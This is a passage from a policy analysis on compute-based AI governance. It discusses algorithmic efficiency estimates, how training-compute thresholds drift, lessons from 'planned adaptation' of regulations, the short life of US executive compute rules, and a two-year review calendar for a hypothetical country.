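Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimates of k come from comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. However, only three model families, all from the Llama series, had enough data to measure k. The two older families gave annual reductions of 5-fold and 4-fold, and the newest gave 20-fold. The full range of estimates ran from no improvement to 50-fold.

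Other estimates are no more precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found gains of roughly 2- to 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2- and 50-fold. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Its 60-fold result averages across those levels, using weights the author chose by judgement.

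| Yearly gain | Source | Compute needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.5×10^25 FLOP | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| 3-fold | Low end in *The Closing Window* | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.8×10^24 FLOP | 890 | 1.3 MW |
| 10-fold | Best guess of Epoch AI | 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 450 kW |
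| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.8×10^22 FLOP | 9 | 13 kW |

At the start, only the ten largest sites in the invented country could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run within 90 days. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell 3-fold a year, then two years later any of the 20 medium sites could train one in 32 days. If it fell 6-fold a year, any of the 30 small sites could do so in 35 days. The power needed for a 90-day run would start at 45 megawatts and fall below 10 megawatts, the limit of reliable satellite detection, after 16 months at the slower rate or 10 months at the faster one.

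*The Closing Window* argues that governments would have to lower their thresholds for monitoring clusters as dangerous training became possible on clusters below them. It concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

The drift may be slower for smaller models. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the run. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or 2.7-fold a year, but for runs of only 10^16 FLOP it could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. If that pattern holds, a 10^23 FLOP threshold for biology models might last longer than a 10^26 FLOP threshold for general ones. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to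 larger runs is a long extrapolation.

### Growth at the frontier

The compute used to train frontier language models has meanwhile grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), with a 90 per cent interval of 4- to 6-fold. At that rate, if officials draft a budget 18 months before they spend the money, frontier training compute will have grown 11-fold by the time they spend it (5^1.5), or between 8- and 15-fold across the interval. A run 11 times as large as Grok 4's, the largest known, would occupy all the invented country's million H100s for more than five months.

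A compute threshold meant to identify frontier developers has to rise as frontier training runs grow, while one meant to catch models with a certain dangerous capability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the government set both at 10^26 FLOP. If frontier training compute grew 5-fold and efficiency improved 3-fold each year, then after two years the first threshold should be 2.5×10^27 FLOP and the second 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is 225 times lower. The plan should therefore set a separate threshold for each purpose.

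The plan should not fix a growth rate either, because the trend could change. Epoch AI finds that longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and that there is little economic reason to train for more than about nine months. Frontier runs could reach that length around 2027. Growth might then slow, although developers could use more chips instead. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the leading developers cannot keep taking a larger share of it indefinitely. Officials should measure both trends again before each review.

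### What research on planned adaptation found

Other regulators have had rules go out of date. McCray and colleagues use the term "planned adaptation" for a policy in which the government commits in advance to re-examine a rule and systematically gathers new facts for that review. They surveyed 32 US initiatives to revise existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found that only five met both conditions.

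More than half of the initiatives failed an earlier test, because the researchers could not confirm that the initiatives had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In other cases, agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency did gather evidence, publishing a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the studies had led to a revision. The annual review of nuclear detection had the same fault.

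Air pollution regulation is their fullest example of success. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the latest research and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new standard. For airborne particles, the reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as the permitted amount. It first regulated all suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, because studies had linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness.

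A review of compute thresholds may need to change the metric as well as the number. If inference comes to matter more than training, officials will need the authority to replace training FLOP with another metric.

The EPA often missed its five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after lawsuits led to court orders. Such delays would be worse for compute, since efficiency gains of 3-fold a year compound to 243-fold in five years. But the lawsuits were possible only because the deadline was in a statute. The survey also found that planned adaptation usually came from outside the agencies, as it did with the EPA. Funding mattered too. After 1995, the panel that updates recommended daily allowances of nutrients lost its core funding and had to find sponsors for each review.

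A 2016 conference considered similar methods for autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine (IRGC, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, 2018). There is still little evidence that these methods work. McCray and colleagues call their survey preliminary, and they did not compare the results of adaptive and ordinary rules. They did show that a government can run such a system for decades, which is useful to know because most promises of regular review are not kept.

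### Fixed objectives and adjustable annexes

The invented country could divide its plan into a main text that only parliament can change and annexes that officials can revise. The main text would contain the objectives, each body's role, companies' duties and the limits on data use. The annexes would hold the thresholds, the table that converts chips to H100-equivalents, and the reporting forms. The November 2026 US rule on remote access similarly includes a mechanism for adding countries to its licensing list, according to National Law Review.

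Officials need clear authority to change an annex. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. Ansari describes a detailed proposal by Erben and colleagues for defining, measuring and updating that threshold.

In the invented country, the AI regulator could raise or lower a threshold by up to a factor of ten each year, enough to match a tenfold efficiency gain. It would publish its evidence and give companies 90 days' notice, during which parliament could reject the change. The technical institute would assess the evidence but have no vote on the threshold. McCray and colleagues found this separation between learning from evidence and changing the rule in all five of their cases.

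The regulator would review the thresholds every six months. Over that period, efficiency improves about 1.7-fold at a yearly rate of 3-fold, and 3.2-fold at a rate of 10-fold, so a threshold would rarely be wrong by much more than a factor of three. Some events should lead to an earlier review:

- In the institute's tests, a model trained with less than a third of the threshold matches one that the threshold was meant to catch.
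- The largest known training run is more than three times as large as at the last review.
- The registered share falls by ten percentage points.
- The compute office misses two planted cases in a row.
- A broad index of AI capabilities suggests that progress has sped up sharply.

At 5-fold growth a year, the largest run triples in about eight months. The second trigger would be met between half-yearly reviews only if growth rose above 9-fold a year.

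The last trigger needs the most caution. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method could usually detect it within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time, on average, when they simulated steady progress. If a real acceleration occurred in one of every ten periods and the method detected 90 per cent of them, only about one alarm in five would be real. An alarm should therefore start a review and never change a threshold automatically.

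A rigid trigger can also miss a real change. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to past data, they found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold around April 2024, just short of their 2-fold threshold for detection. The regulator should be free to call an early review without a trigger, provided it publishes its reasons.

Reporting duties can also have an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping each one. In the invented country, the duty to report each data item would expire after two years unless parliament renewed it. A busy parliament might let a useful duty lapse by accident, so the law could extend all the duties once, for six months, if parliament had not voted.

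### Two US rules that did not last

Two major US rules on compute came from the executive branch, and neither survived a change of president. The first was the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. He imposed it without a new vote in Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a much older law on industry and national defence. Officials were already beginning to apply the duty by late January 2024, and Boak reported that the Commerce Department had also drafted a rule for US cloud companies with foreign AI developers as customers.

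President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, about 15 months after Biden signed it and before BIS had finalized its proposed rule requiring regular reports. The Defense Production Act allowed presidents to demand these reports but did not require them to.

The AI Diffusion Rule was even shorter-lived. BIS issued it on 15 January 2025, days before Biden left office, and companies had until 15 May to comply, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule let 19 low-risk countries import advanced chips almost freely, blocked almost all imports by 25 embargoed countries, and capped imports by all others, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*.

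Countries in the middle group objected, as did Nvidia and AMD, which argued that the limits would send customers to China. Microsoft's president told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). Some other AI companies supported the rule. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

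The promised replacement took much longer. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The department had just promised that any new rule would not resemble Biden's Diffusion Rule, which it called burdensome, but people familiar with the draft told Freifeld (2026) that it seemed quite burdensome too. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, 18 months after saying it would.

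Even the November rule may be vulnerable in court. BIS had previously advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new legislation. BIS then issued the rule before Congress passed the bill. If a court agrees with BIS's earlier view, it could strike down part of the rule even while the president supports it.

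Speed is the main argument for executive action. The 2023 duty took about three months to begin, while the EU took more than five years to get from a proposed law to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. A statute is harder to withdraw, but it does not guarantee enforcement, since a government can underfund the responsible office. Numbers written into a statute are also hard to correct. The 1977 clean air law avoided this by requiring reviews and leaving the standards to the EPA, and the reviews continued under presidents of both parties.

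Two executive rules in one country were withdrawn, each after a new party took power. This suggests that a government should use executive action to start a plan and legislation to keep it going, although two cases in one country do not prove that every executive rule will be short-lived. In the invented country, the law that sets the reporting duties would also set the review dates.

### The cost of constant revision

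Companies can reasonably object to rules that change every few months. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so its owner would go through four threshold reviews before it opened. McCray and colleagues suggest that regulated firms may prefer a badly designed rule to a changing one that upsets their business plans. Uncertainty about future rules also makes planning harder. Before the November rule, Mondaq described an industry stuck in an interim phase, unsure how to prepare for restrictions that might replace the Diffusion Rule.

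The direct cost of adjusting a threshold should be modest. If each change took one employee at each of the invented country's 60 operators a month, it would cost the operators $1.25 million in total. Two changes a year would add $2.5 million to the $14 million they already spend on reporting. The regulator could reduce this cost by changing a threshold only when the evidence supported a change of at least a factor of two. A new threshold would also affect only who has to report, not who may build. If a government later used the same threshold to restrict training, companies would need much longer notice.

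Companies can face sudden changes even under fixed rules. Exporters had four months to prepare for the Diffusion Rule, then learned two days before the deadline that they would not have to comply. A published calendar would at least tell them when the rules might change.

Lobbying is the harder part of the objection to answer. Each review gives companies another chance to weaken the rules, and large developers can send lawyers and engineers to every one. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups avoid reopening old rules because they expect to be at a disadvantage. Publishing the evidence before the regulator decides would make weak arguments easier to spot, but it would not give a university group the staff to answer them twice a year. The half-yearly reviews should therefore cover only the annexes. Parliament would reconsider companies' duties and the limits on data use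 once every two years, when critics could concentrate their efforts.

Officials also told McCray and colleagues that they could barely afford to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. The invented country should budget separately for reviewing its rules. Two full-time reviewers would cost $500,000 a year, just over 1 per cent of the plan's budget.

### A two-year calendar

The calendar below follows the order in which the invented country builds its data sources.

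| Month | What happens | Accountable body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government adopts the plan, publishes the indicators and first thresholds, and starts drafting the law | Head of government |
| 3 | The list of sites is complete | Compute office |
| 6 | First threshold review, which relies on published research because the registry is not ready | AI regulator |
| 9 | The registry is complete, and officials compare it with an independent estimate of national capacity | Compute office |
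| 12 | Second threshold review | AI regulator |
| 12 | First yearly report on the indicators, with a ranked list of gaps for the next budget | Compute office |
| 15 | Independent report on the indicators and the first exercises | Audit office |
| 18 | Third threshold review | AI regulator |
| 18 | Decision on whether to extend the location checks beyond five sites | Compute office |
| 21 | First full chip accounts, and a draft of the revised plan for public comment | Compute office |
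| 24 | Fourth threshold review | AI regulator |
| 24 | Vote on the revised plan and on which data items to renew | Parliament |

The first yearly report will have no figure for unexplained chips, because the accounts need a full year of registry data. If officials draft the third year's budget 18 months ahead, they will do so around month 6, before the registry is complete. The finance ministry should hold back part of that year's money until it has seen the audit office's report in month 15.

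The audit office would run five exercises a year without telling anyone in the compute office the dates, so the calendar leaves the exercises out.
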